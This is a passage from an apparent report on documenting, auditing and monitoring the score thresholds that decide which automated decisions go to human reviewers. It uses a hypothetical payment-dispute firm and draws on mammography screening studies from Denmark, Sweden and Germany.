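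The record needs separate entries for expected coverage and expected error, because both can change while the stated target stays the same. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of DERM, a system that assesses photographs of skin lesions at two British hospital trusts. It includes DERM's sensitivity targets, the dates of each version and the reason for the April 2022 update. The targets did not change, but in Birmingham the share of patients whom DERM marked as eligible for discharge rose from 26.8% to 41.2%.

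The new version caught 98.9% of cancers there, up from 96.0%. It caught 87.4% of all lesions that needed a referral, including precancerous ones, down from 93.4%. The two versions assessed different patients, so the mix of cases may explain part of these changes. A dermatologist checked every proposed discharge. Someone who saw only the targets would have missed both changes.

The record should also state the review capacity the firm assumed. Without it, a later reader may take the threshold for a judgement about acceptable risk when it was a compromise over staffing. The remaining fields are the owner, the approver, the reason, the date and the review date.

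If the threshold changes with queue length or staffing, the firm can record the rule that sets it and the rule's limits instead of a single value, along with each day's effective cutoff. Other settings that keep cases away from reviewers, such as silencing repeat alerts, also belong in the record.

Finally, nobody should be able to remove awkward facts from old entries, as U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer did with the alert caps. If the software only lets people add entries, a correction leaves the original in place.

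### An entry for the move from 6% to 10%

Suppose that, in the £50 example, the 92,000 daily cases below the 6% cutoff have an average 0.5% chance of error. The entry for raising the cutoff to 10% might look like this, with invented dates and job titles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Defer cases with more than a 10% estimated chance of error (previously 6%) |
| Version | Model 3.2, unchanged since the last full validation |
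| Population | All payment disputes, about 100,000 a day |
| Data | Scores from January 2026; outcomes of 2,000 disputes from autumn 2025 that scored between 6% and 10% |
| Method | Lowest cutoff at which expected deferrals do not exceed review capacity |
| Expected coverage | 95% (previously 92%) |
| Expected selective risk | 0.74% (previously 0.50%) |
| Expected errors, including reviewers' | 800 a day (620 at 6% with enough reviewers) |
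| Review capacity | 5,000 a day: 50 reviewers, 100 cases each, 2% error rate |
| Cost | £3,000 a day more than a 6% cutoff with enough reviewers |
| Reason | Workload; no new evidence about accuracy |
| Owner | Head of dispute operations |
| Approver | Head of customer protection |
| In force from | 2 March 2026 |
| Review date | 13 April 2026, with a report on hiring |
| Expiry date | 29 May 2026, when the cutoff returns to 6% |

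The estimates of errors and cost depend on the 2,000 past disputes. If the system's provisional decision was wrong in 160 of them, its error rate on such cases is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 9%. The best estimate is then that the move to 10% would add 180 errors a day, with a range of 145 to 220. The approver should see that range, and the firm should compare it with the actual errors on the review date.

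### Controls on changes

Raising the cutoff shortens the queue immediately, so the change needs approval from someone who is not responsible for the queue or its staffing budget. The approver should also be able to check the estimates against the underlying data, since the person who wants the change writes the request and will naturally present it well.

The stated reason for a change should separate workload from evidence, because the same change can be right for one reason and wrong for the other. Suppose the firm had found that its reviewers err 6% of the time instead of 2%. The cost formula would then give a cutoff of 4% + 6% = 10%, and moving to it would save £3,000 a day, because reviewing the 3,000 cases between 6% and 10% would cost more than it saved. If the reason is a staff shortage and reviewers still err 2% of the time, the same move loses £3,000 a day. If the firm later hires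 30 equally good reviewers, it should reverse a change made for workload but not one made on evidence. If both reasons apply, the firm can split the move into two entries.

An expiry date stops a temporary change from staying in place just because nobody gets round to reversing it. Meta, for instance, was slow to restore thresholds it had changed during a surge of posts in 2023. Expiry does not fix the reviewer shortage that led to the change. If the firm still has only 50 reviewers on 29 May, going back to 6% will add 3,000 cases a day to the backlog, so the approver will probably renew the 10% cutoff. But the approver must then record the renewal in a new entry, with a new estimate of the consequences.

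A simple program can catch changes that bypass approval by comparing the live settings with the latest approved entry every hour and alerting the approver to any difference. It should check the model version, the rules for repeat alerts and the handling of overflow cases as well as the threshold. Ciurescu and colleagues recommend requiring validation after a vendor's upgrade or a change of equipment, rather than treating either as routine maintenance. They would keep a fixed set of the programme's own past examinations, with known outcomes, and score each new version on it before use.

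A limit on cumulative change is meant to prevent the threshold from being loosened too far in small steps. The firm could go from 6% to 10% in eight steps of half a percentage point. If the 3,000 cases are evenly spread, each step takes 375 cases away from reviewers. The first step adds about 16 errors to the usual 620 a day, which no one would notice because the daily total varies by around 25 by chance. Someone who approved each step separately could end up allowing 180 extra errors a day.

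The firm should therefore measure each proposed change against the last full validation, when it estimated the error rate on a fresh labelled sample. Suppose it requires a new validation once coverage has risen by more than one percentage point. The first two steps would together move 750 cases and go through, but the third would bring the total to 1,125 and trigger a new validation. A limit on coverage works better here than a limit on the cutoff, because it also catches a new model that automates more cases at the same cutoff. The update to DERM would have exceeded such a limit, even though it may well have been an improvement.

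There is little direct evidence on how well these controls work for AI thresholds. Ciurescu and colleagues note that screening programmes already use similar quality checks for human readers and image quality. They say the monitoring data needed to learn how to validate changing AI systems does not yet exist, and they want programmes to publish such data.

### How often organisations document their thresholds

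Published claims about how much work a system saves are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. Ciurescu and colleagues found that mammography studies reported reductions in reading workload from 38.3% to 62.6%, and declined to average them. The operator determines the saving by choosing the triage threshold, so in their words "it is a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". A hospital that bought the system from the MASAI trial could save much more or much less than the trial's 44%.

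Nine of the 26 studies in the review gave enough detail to compare sensitivity and specificity. Three matched the threshold to a human reader's specificity, four used a cutoff from the vendor or built into the model, and two chose the cutoff that looked best on the test data. Ciurescu and colleagues identified the rule for setting the threshold in all nine, but other studies may be less clear, since these nine reported more than most. Of all 26 studies, 21 named the system and its version.

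Documentation for hospital prediction models has been patchier. Patel and colleagues looked for thresholds in 22 independent tests of Epic's models, but their table of thresholds with performance figures covers only nine. One likely reason is that all 22 studies reported the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score ranks patients and doesn't depend on a threshold. Researchers can therefore publish a result without saying where a hospital should set the alert threshold.

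*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 reporting guidelines with the documents, called "model briefs", that Epic gave hospitals for 12 of its most widely used models in March 2021.

| Information | Guidelines that request it | Briefs that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ideally at a predefined threshold | 9 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
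| Specificity, ideally at a predefined threshold | 8 of 15 | 1 of 12 |
| How the model is updated or locally tuned | 8 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| Model version | 6 of 15 | 5 of 11 |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 10 of 15 | 0 of 12 |

At most five of the briefs gave a sensitivity for a stated threshold. The exact number is unclear because a brief could qualify without naming one. The reviewers gave Epic credit when in doubt, even counting advice to contact a support representative as a description of how to test the model in a new setting. The briefs have changed since then, and Epic added confidence intervals after discussing an early version of the paper with its authors. But Patel and colleagues' references show that reading the briefs still requires institutional access, which makes them hard for a patient or journalist to check.

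Public information about approved medical devices often lacks the detail needed to explain a threshold. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared in the United States between 1995 and 2023. Study details were available for 53.3% of them and a sample size for 46.7%. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) found performance results for 10 of 14 radiology products certified in Europe, but only six had information about which medical settings they suited or had not been tested in. The researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, so they may have missed some documents.

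Model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, do little better. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that about 60% of the 55,280 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had no card in July 2022. Only 6.9% of the 378 cards it examined had a section on metrics, where a reader would probably look for a threshold. By 2025, more than 90% of a sample of 100 cards included evaluation metrics, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Thresholds are not among the 11 types of information that *AI Transparency Atlas* found recurring across the cards.

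Audits of model cards have also rarely covered thresholds. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) assessed 132 documents using 22 questions, none of them about thresholds. Nobody seems to have published a count for system cards either. These are the longer documents that developers release with large language models. The low figures for metrics and versions suggest that thresholds are rarely documented, but without a direct count nobody can give a reliable percentage.

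A developer may have good reason not to specify a threshold. Many shared models are components that other organisations build into their own products, and the developer can't know how serious the consequences of an error will be there or how many reviewers will be available. A developer can publish error rates at several thresholds, but only the organisation that uses the model can record which one it chose and why. An editorial in the journal JMIR AI, *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies*, asks researchers to document and justify their threshold, and warns that the common default of 0.5 is not always a good choice.

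### Evasion and urgent changes

Publishing a threshold can help people avoid it. If a bank announced that it never checked transfers below £5,000, a money launderer could send £4,900 at a time. A cutoff on a model's score is harder to exploit because the launderer usually can't see the score, but someone who sends enough test payments may learn what gets through. The risk is much smaller in medicine, where patients have no reason to evade a cancer screen. The risk of evasion is also a weak reason to keep the thresholds for police face searches secret, since a person can't alter a custody photograph that the police already hold.

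Where the risk is real, a firm can publish its coverage and error rates and show the thresholds only to auditors. The public then has to rely on the auditors, so their access matters. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists that access as one of six features that a report on an AI audit should describe. An auditor who saw every change for the past two years can say much more than one who saw only the current setting. Taking the history directly from the software would also help, because a summary by the firm's staff may leave out the changes that matter most.

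The other common objection is that approvals slow down urgent changes. A fraud attack may begin at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, or a third of the reviewers may be ill on the same day. The person on duty should then be able to change the threshold immediately, within a limit the firm has set in advance. The software can create the entry automatically and restore the old value after, say, 72 hours unless the approver extends the change. The firm should treat a second extension as a request for a lasting change and require a full entry.

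For less urgent changes, waiting for approval is usually less harmful than going ahead without it. A day's wait for approval of the 10% cutoff adds 3,000 cases to the firm's queue, while the firm loses about £1.1 million if nobody reconsiders the cutoff for a year.

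## Testing the cases that no one reviews

The entry for the 10% cutoff predicts 240 errors a day among the 3,000 disputes the system took over from reviewers. Under the 6% cutoff, the firm could have checked a figure like that at no extra cost by counting how often reviewers overruled the system on those disputes. Now nobody reviews them, so if the model gets worse on these cases, the firm's records may never show it. Loosening the threshold has therefore also removed much of the evidence that could show the change was a mistake.

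The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get a known outcome, because the other cases may be quite different. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical diagnosis, credit, financial auditing and content moderation. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to a 1983 paper. If only patients with a worrying result on a first test get the definitive test, a study of those patients gives a distorted estimate of the first test's accuracy.

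De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. A common correction gives extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones. Under a strict cutoff, no dispute between 6% and 10% gets a review, so there are no reviewed cases in that range to weight.

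Some outcomes become known without a review. Deng (2026) notes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that fraud teams often learn later whether a payment was fraudulent, from investigations, disputes and chargebacks. A cardholder will probably report a fraudulent payment that the system cleared. But a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so an honest customer may stay in the records as a fraudster unless they complain.

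### Why complaints and appeals mislead

Suppose 1,500 of the 3,000 disputes go against the customer and 120 of those decisions are wrong, an error rate of 8%. If 10% of the wrongly refused customers complain and 1% of the correctly refused customers do, the firm receives 12 justified complaints and about 14 unjustified ones. A manager who divides the justified complaints by the number of refusals would estimate the error rate at 0.8%. A manager who uses the share of complaints that were justified would estimate it at 46%.

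The firm will hear even less about the 1,500 disputes that customers won, since someone who wrongly gets a refund has no reason to object. Complaints also fall if the firm makes its complaint form harder to find. Complaints can still help the firm discover kinds of mistake that nobody had thought to look for, but it needs a random sample to estimate how common those mistakes are.

### Drawing the sample

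A basic audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from all automated cases.
2. Draw a denser sample from the cases just beyond the threshold (below-threshold testing).
3. Have people decide the sampled cases without seeing the score or the system's decision.
4. Compare the system's error rate with the reviewers' error rate on similar cases.
5. Act on the result according to a rule fixed before the audit began.

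The broad sample is meant to catch confident mistakes far from the threshold, but it is nearly useless for judging the move from 6% to 10%. Of 300 cases drawn from all 95,000 that the system decides, only about nine would come from the newly automated group. The whole sample would contain about 2.2 errors on average, compared with 1.5 before the change. If the firm draws all 300 from the newly automated cases, it should find about 24 errors, compared with 6 if people had reviewed them.

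The firm has to weight the two samples when it combines them. Suppose it finds 3 errors in 600 of the other 92,000 cases and 24 in the 300 new cases. Pooling the samples gives 27 errors in 900, or 3%. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group (92,000 and 3,000 cases) gives 460 + 240 = 700 errors in 95,000 cases, or 0.74%, which matches the entry.

Banks often call this kind of check below-the-line testing, but the term can also mean a weaker check. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* uses it to mean changing the thresholds in a test environment and measuring the output. This shows a bank how many more alerts a lower threshold would produce, but investigators have to look at some of those alerts to learn whether they matter.

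#### Hiding the score, and checking the checkers

A reviewer who knows that the system was 95% confident may be inclined to agree with it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD mammography study, in which radiologists worked without seeing the software's results. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) used stricter blinding to check data for training language models. Three reviewers examined 400 of 6,913 items without seeing the model's judgments or each other's answers. A firm can also mix audit cases into the ordinary queue so that reviewers don't know which ones they are.

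When the system is very accurate, reviewers' mistakes can greatly inflate its measured error rate. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the 92,000 easier cases, and the system got 5 of those 1,000 wrong. Reviewers who err 2% of the time will probably spot all 5, but they will also disagree with about 20 correct decisions. If the firm counts every disagreement as a system error, it will report an error rate of 2.5% instead of 0.5%. A second reviewer can correct most of these mistakes with little extra work by examining only the 25 disagreements.

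### How many cases to check

As with the earlier risk limits, finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. For any error-free sample, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With 24 errors in 300, the observed rate is 8% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 12%. This is easily enough to show that the system does worse than reviewers who err 2% of the time, but not to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 10%.

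The approver has already accepted an 8% error rate in the new group, so the audit mainly needs to detect a higher one. The rule might be to return the cutoff to 6% if a sample of 300 cases contains 33 or more errors. If the true error rate is 8%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the true rate has risen to 12%, the audit will detect the increase about 73% of the time. Sampling 600 cases and acting on 60 or more errors raises that to about 94%, with a similar risk of a false alarm.

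Without a rule fixed in advance, a manager who sees 35 errors can call the sample unlucky and ask for another, but would probably not ask for another after seeing 15.

A system can have a low error rate among unreviewed cases and still miss many of the cases it is supposed to find. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software failures, two people checked 600 reports that an initial filter had excluded and found that 596 of them (99.3%) were correctly excluded. Scaling the four errors up to all the excluded reports gives an estimate of about 45 missed failures, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. The study had found 264 failures in the reports it kept, so it had found somewhere between 70% and 95% of the total. A bank could similarly mislead its directors if it reported only the percentage of closed alerts that it was right to close.

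### When errors are too rare to sample

At a rate of 0.026%, a figure from Danish breast screening, a sample of 300 examinations would contain about 0.08 cancers on average. More than nine in ten such samples would contain none, and their 1% upper bound would be almost 40 times the true rate. A programme would need to check about 3,850 examinations to expect one cancer.

The cancer rate depends heavily on where the programme sets its threshold. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* found 1.4 cancers per 1,000 among the lower-scoring half of examinations. Even at that rate, 300 examinations would contain only 0.4 cancers on average. These few cancers can be serious. All seven in that half were invasive, and three were 20 mm across.

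A larger sample would not fully solve the problem, because radiologists miss cancers too. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, which covered Southern Denmark, 558 of 2,033 cancers (27%) were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. A radiologist who rereads a sampled image might well miss the same cancer again.

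Screening programmes therefore need to follow women for years or link their records to a cancer registry. A registry covers every woman whose examination the software cleared, and nobody has to reread the images, but the results are delayed. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, counted an examination as free of cancer only after two further negative screening rounds, or up to six years of follow-up. The MASAI trial screened its last participants in December 2022, according to AJMC, and each woman then needed two years of follow-up. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with standard screening, among 106,000 women. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11, so even a trial of this size can't measure small changes in missed cancers precisely.

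### Charts of coverage and override rates

Audits produce results slowly, so organisations also watch figures their software already records. A control chart plots such a figure over time, with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. With 100,000 cases a day and 95% coverage, chance alone would rarely move coverage by more than 0.2 percentage points, so a chart would show a jump from 92% to 95% on the day it happened. In practice, the limits have to be wider because the mix of cases changes with the day of the week.

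A coverage chart doesn't show a rise in errors if the scores stay the same. The error rate among the 3,000 newly automated cases could double while coverage stayed at 95%. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, adds that a deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases.

The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which a person reverses the system's provisional decision. It is more informative because it involves a human judgement, but it can mislead when the threshold moves. Under the 6% cutoff, reviewers who made no mistakes would overrule the system on 15.5% of the 8,000 cases they saw. Under the 10% cutoff, they would see only the 5,000 riskiest cases and overrule it on 20%. Someone looking at the chart might wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

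The override rate is probably most useful near the threshold. Reviewers should overrule the system on about 11% of the cases it scored between 10% and 12%. If that figure climbs to 18%, the system is probably making more errors on the unreviewed cases just below 10% too, and the firm has good reason to audit them immediately. However, the override rate won't reveal a problem that affects only the automated cases.

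### Tests that allow repeated looks

A firm that audits 30 of the newly automated cases every day will want to look at the results before it has 300, but ordinary tests assume it looks only once. Even if it waits for each batch of 300 and applies the 33-error rule, it has about a 77% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within its limit. The firm starts with an imaginary £1 and, after each audited case, multiplies its money by

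1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 8% and λ = 0.54, each error multiplies the money by about 1.5 and each correct decision by about 0.957. At an error rate of exactly 8%, these cancel out on average. The chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 5%, so the firm can raise the alarm at that point. If the true rate is 12%, this takes roughly 310 audited cases.

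One weakness is that the money shrinks while the system performs well. After a good year, the firm might have a tiny fraction of a penny left, and a new problem would take a long time to build it back up to £20. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test avoids this by resetting the money to £1 whenever it falls below that. The resets make false alarms more likely, so the alarm level must be higher. With a level of £3,000, false alarms will be at least 3,000 audited cases apart on average, or 100 days at 30 audits a day.

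The table shows roughly how long such a test takes when the error rate rises from 8%, if the bet size suits the new rate.

| New error rate | Extra errors per day | Audited cases before the alarm | Days at 30 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 840 | 28 |
| 16% | 240 | 230 | 8 |
| 24% | 480 | 70 | 2 to 3 |

The smallest rise in errors does the most damage before the firm detects it. Over 28 days, 120 extra errors a day add up to 3,360 and cost £168,000. With 300 audits a day, the firm would detect the rise in about three days and avoid about £150,000 of that cost. But the 270 extra audits a day would cost about £197,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves only if such rises happened more than once a year.

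Timans and colleagues test every candidate threshold separately and discard the thresholds that fail. Their limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so it would not cover the choices of a firm that always switched to the loosest surviving threshold. The method also assumes that the true outcome becomes known after each decision, which rarely happens with automated decisions.

### Monitoring with few labels

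A cheaper plan is to audit a few cases in normal times and many more when something looks wrong, but the extra audits can start late. If a monitor checks one case in 100 and the error rate rises just after a check, 99 cases go by before the next one. Cao (2026) proved in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that no rule that chooses its audits only from past audit results can avoid this kind of delay. For the firm, 99 of the newly automated cases arrive in less than an hour. A hospital that automates 20 cases a day would wait about five days before it began to collect evidence.

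The monitor can shorten the wait by tracking inputs, such as customers' ages or payment sizes, which can be observed without an audit. When the inputs change, it starts auditing heavily, but it raises an alarm only on the audit results because a change in the inputs can be harmless. Cao tested an income-prediction model on people from outside California. The inputs changed by similar amounts in South Dakota and Washington, DC, but the error rate rose to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC. After a harmless change, the monitor may require labels for almost every case, which could overwhelm a small team. It also needs some routine audits to catch increases in the error rate that occur while the inputs stay the same.

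*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements human audits with rough judgments from a second model. Suppose the second model flags 5% of the unaudited decisions as wrong. On the 300 cases that people audited, it flags 5.5%, but people find that 8% are wrong. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate by about 2.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 5% + 2.5% = 7.5%. The correction removes the second model's bias, and if that model mostly agrees with people, the estimate is also more precise than one from the audits alone. In tests that included monitoring a language model, this method detected rising error rates sooner than methods that used only human labels. Methods that use no human labels depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

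#### How old the evidence can be

Deng proved that past outcomes and current scores are not enough to guarantee that today's error rate is low. The records could be the same whether every current automated decision is right or every one is wrong. Any guarantee also requires an assumption about how fast the error rate can rise.

In Deng's method, the organisation sets a maximum rate of increase before it sees the audit results. It multiplies this by the average age of the audits and adds the answer to the upper bound on the error rate. The system may automate a group of cases only if the total is within the limit. If the audits find no errors, the smallest sufficient number is

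n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (α − ρ)),

rounded up, where α is the limit, ρ is the allowance for age and δ is the accepted chance of wrongly approving automation. With a 2% limit and a 5% chance, 149 fresh audits are enough. If the allowance uses up one percentage point of the limit, the organisation needs 299, and at 1.5 points it needs 598.

Deng tried the method on public fraud datasets with simulated audits. In one example, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days contained 85 errors. The upper bound was 1.906%, which met the 2% limit only because Deng had set the allowance to zero. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would have ruled out that threshold. The earlier data were too sparse to estimate a realistic allowance, so the organisation has to choose one and justify it.

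### Who pays for audits, and who can cancel them

Audits usually need the same reviewers whose shortage led to the looser threshold. Thirty audits a day cost the firm £60 and use 0.6% of its review capacity. When reviewers are fully booked, each audit also displaces the review of a case with about a 10% chance of error, and that review would have saved £4 in errors. But if reviewers audit a case before the decision takes effect, they can also correct it, which saves £3 on average in the newly automated group. The net loss is then about £1 per audit.

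More auditing can reduce the total workload. On Deng's dataset of online payments, with outcomes arriving three days late, people handled 27.0% of all cases when the audit rate was 5% and 23.2% when it was 10%, because the extra evidence allowed the system to automate more cases. At higher rates, the audits added more work than they saved, and the share people handled rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and 37.6% at 30%.

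Incentives may matter more than cost in deciding whether these tests are run. A manager who raised the cutoff to shorten the queue gains nothing from an audit that might reverse the change, and cancelling the audit frees up reviewers immediately. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that below-threshold tests should lead to more investigations. Stopping the tests, as the bank did in 2012, avoids producing evidence for that argument.

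Some banks in Hong Kong have arrangements that would make this harder. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a report by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, describes a bank whose model closes low-risk alerts automatically. Staff check a sample, and the bank tracks the percentage that the model closed wrongly. Banks in the review generally reported performance figures to an oversight committee every quarter, so the committee would at least notice if a figure were missing. A few also brought in outside experts.

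The firm in the example could give the head of customer protection, who approved the 10% cutoff, control of the audit budget, and treat any reduction in the audit sample as a change to the threshold. It could also adopt Deng's default, which returns cases to reviewers when there is too little recent evidence to justify automation. The head of dispute operations would then have a reason to protect the 30 daily audits, because cancelling them would eventually add 3,000 cases a day to the queue.

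## Reducing human review on clinical evidence

The firm in the example can usually find out within weeks whether a looser cutoff was a mistake, but cancer services often need two years of follow-up to count the cancers they missed. Several services have reduced human review anyway and published their results, so outsiders can judge how well the evidence supports the change.

### Denmark's move from 5 to 7

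In the Capital Region of Denmark, two radiologists used to read every screening mammogram. From 18 November 2021, only one read the examinations that AI software scored at 5 or below on its 10-point scale. On 3 May 2022, the programme raised this limit to 7, according to *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues. Two radiologists still read the rest, now with help from the software.

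In the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, Ilse Vejborg, the head of the screening programme, describes a shortage of specialists and says that "our goal was to reduce the workload without compromising quality". *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that the region bought and installed the software in three months. If the software and the single radiologist disagree, the case goes to a consensus discussion, and a radiologist always makes the final decision.

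The scheme grew out of simulations on 114,421 past examinations. In the first, the software replaced the radiologists completely and caught as many cancers as they had, but the number of healthy women recalled rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues then tested the mixed scheme, in which two radiologists read only the examinations that scored between 5 and a very high upper threshold. This would have caught 779 of 1,118 cancers, compared with the radiologists' 791, and avoided a quarter of the false alarms and 62.6% of the reading.

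The region adopted a more cautious scheme than the one it had simulated, because one radiologist still reads every low-scoring examination. However, the simulation used a limit of 5, so it does not directly support the adopted limit of 7. Having one reader below 7 may well be safer than having none below 5, but this has not been tested.

The share of examinations that lost their second reader in May 2022 is also uncertain, but it was probably less than a fifth. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* reports that each point on the scale covered about a tenth of mammograms in an older version of the software. At that rate, the two extra points would cover a fifth of examinations, but the Danish simulation removed 62.6% of the reading with a limit of only 5, which suggests that Danish scores run lower. Over the first 11 months of the scheme,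 which included both limits, 67% of examinations had one reader and the total number of readings fell by 33.5%.

#### Recall and detection

The recall rate was 3.09% in the year before the software arrived, 2.72% under the limit of 5 and 2.29% under the limit of 7. With about 79,000 screenings in the AI period, chance is unlikely to explain the second drop. But a second reader mostly adds suspicions, so removing one should lower the recall rate whether those suspicions were right or wrong. The second drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms, more missed cancers or both.

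Detection rates could help tell these apart, but Vejborg gives separate figures for before and after 3 May only for the recall rate. For the AI period as a whole, radiologists found cancer in 0.82% of women, up from 0.70%. About half of the increase came from cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, some of which would never have done so.

The radiologists who read alone recalled 215 women from 53,438 low-scoring examinations and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare earlier images, which the software did not have, and this is a good reason to keep the remaining reader.

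Those 14 cancers were roughly 2% of all the cancers the programme found in the period. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports a similar share in Norway, where the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. The similarity is mildly reassuring about single reading, though the two programmes differ in many ways.

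#### Why the two periods can't isolate the threshold

When some examinations moved to a single reader, the software also began providing decision support for those that two radiologists still read. That support may have helped them find more cancers, and any such gain would have occurred even if every examination had kept two readers. Overall detection could therefore have risen even if single reading missed some cancers that a second reader would have found.

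The median interval between the women's screenings had also risen, from 845 days to 993, which gave tumours almost five more months to grow. The staff shortage that prompted the AI scheme may have lengthened the interval too. Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening (2024), the annual report of the national quality database for screening, found that only one of Denmark's five regions still screened women every two years, give or take three months, and attributed the programme's problems to a lack of resources.

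Vejborg compared women who had waited similar lengths of time. Detection was higher with AI in all three groups, but the difference was statistically significant in only one (0.64% before and 0.96% after). So the longer wait probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

The fall in recalls from 3.09% to 2.46% with AI is less impressive than it looks, because 3.09% was unusually high. The rate in the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020, was 2.5%. A diagnostic examination takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings, so about 370 fewer recalls would save as much time as another 11,000 to 18,000 readings, on top of the 39,000 saved directly. But some of that extra saving might have come without the software, if recalls were going to return to normal anyway.

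#### Interval cancers

The region raised its limit when the scheme was less than six months old. No woman screened under the scheme had reached two years of follow-up, so no one could yet know how many interval cancers the first limit had led to. The evaluation published in 2024 followed women for at least 180 days, long enough to confirm most cancers found at screening but not to count the missed ones. In 2026, Vejborg still listed data on interval cancers as the next step.

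A later study by Lauritzen does report interval cancers, for 270,974 women before and after a programme introduced AI. Its abstract doesn't name the programme, but the lead author and design match those of the Danish study. Interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers, and sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%. These are the same result, since the two percentages add up to 100% in each period.

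The share of interval cancers can fall just because screening finds more cancers, and detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000 women. Combining these rates with the percentages gives about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods, assuming all the figures cover the same women. The extra detection therefore did not noticeably reduce the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. The number did not rise either, which is reassuring for a programme that had cut its reading by 36%.

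### A randomised trial and a study that kept both readers

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, so differences in waiting times or staffing should affect both groups equally. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. The trial cut the number of readings by 44%, so about 88% of examinations must have had a single reader. Its threshold for reducing human review was much looser than Denmark's.

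*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. The true effect could still be an 18% increase, or about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

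Other results, however, favored the AI group, which had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or locally advanced ones (38 against 48). Specificity was the same in both groups, so the additional detection did not come with more false alarms overall.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional 1.4 would probably not have appeared within two years. The paper's expert panel still sees a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them earlier may improve treatment, but this will take longer to show.

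MASAI is good evidence that a programme can give most women a single reader if the software also helps that reader find cancers. It can't show whether 5, 7 or 9 is the best limit, because the trial used the same limit for every woman in the AI group.

#### PRAIM in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study made a smaller change. Two radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged some examinations as normal and displayed an alert if a radiologist saw nothing wrong in one it had rated highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues explain that the developers used past examinations to set the thresholds so that about 60% would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger an alert.

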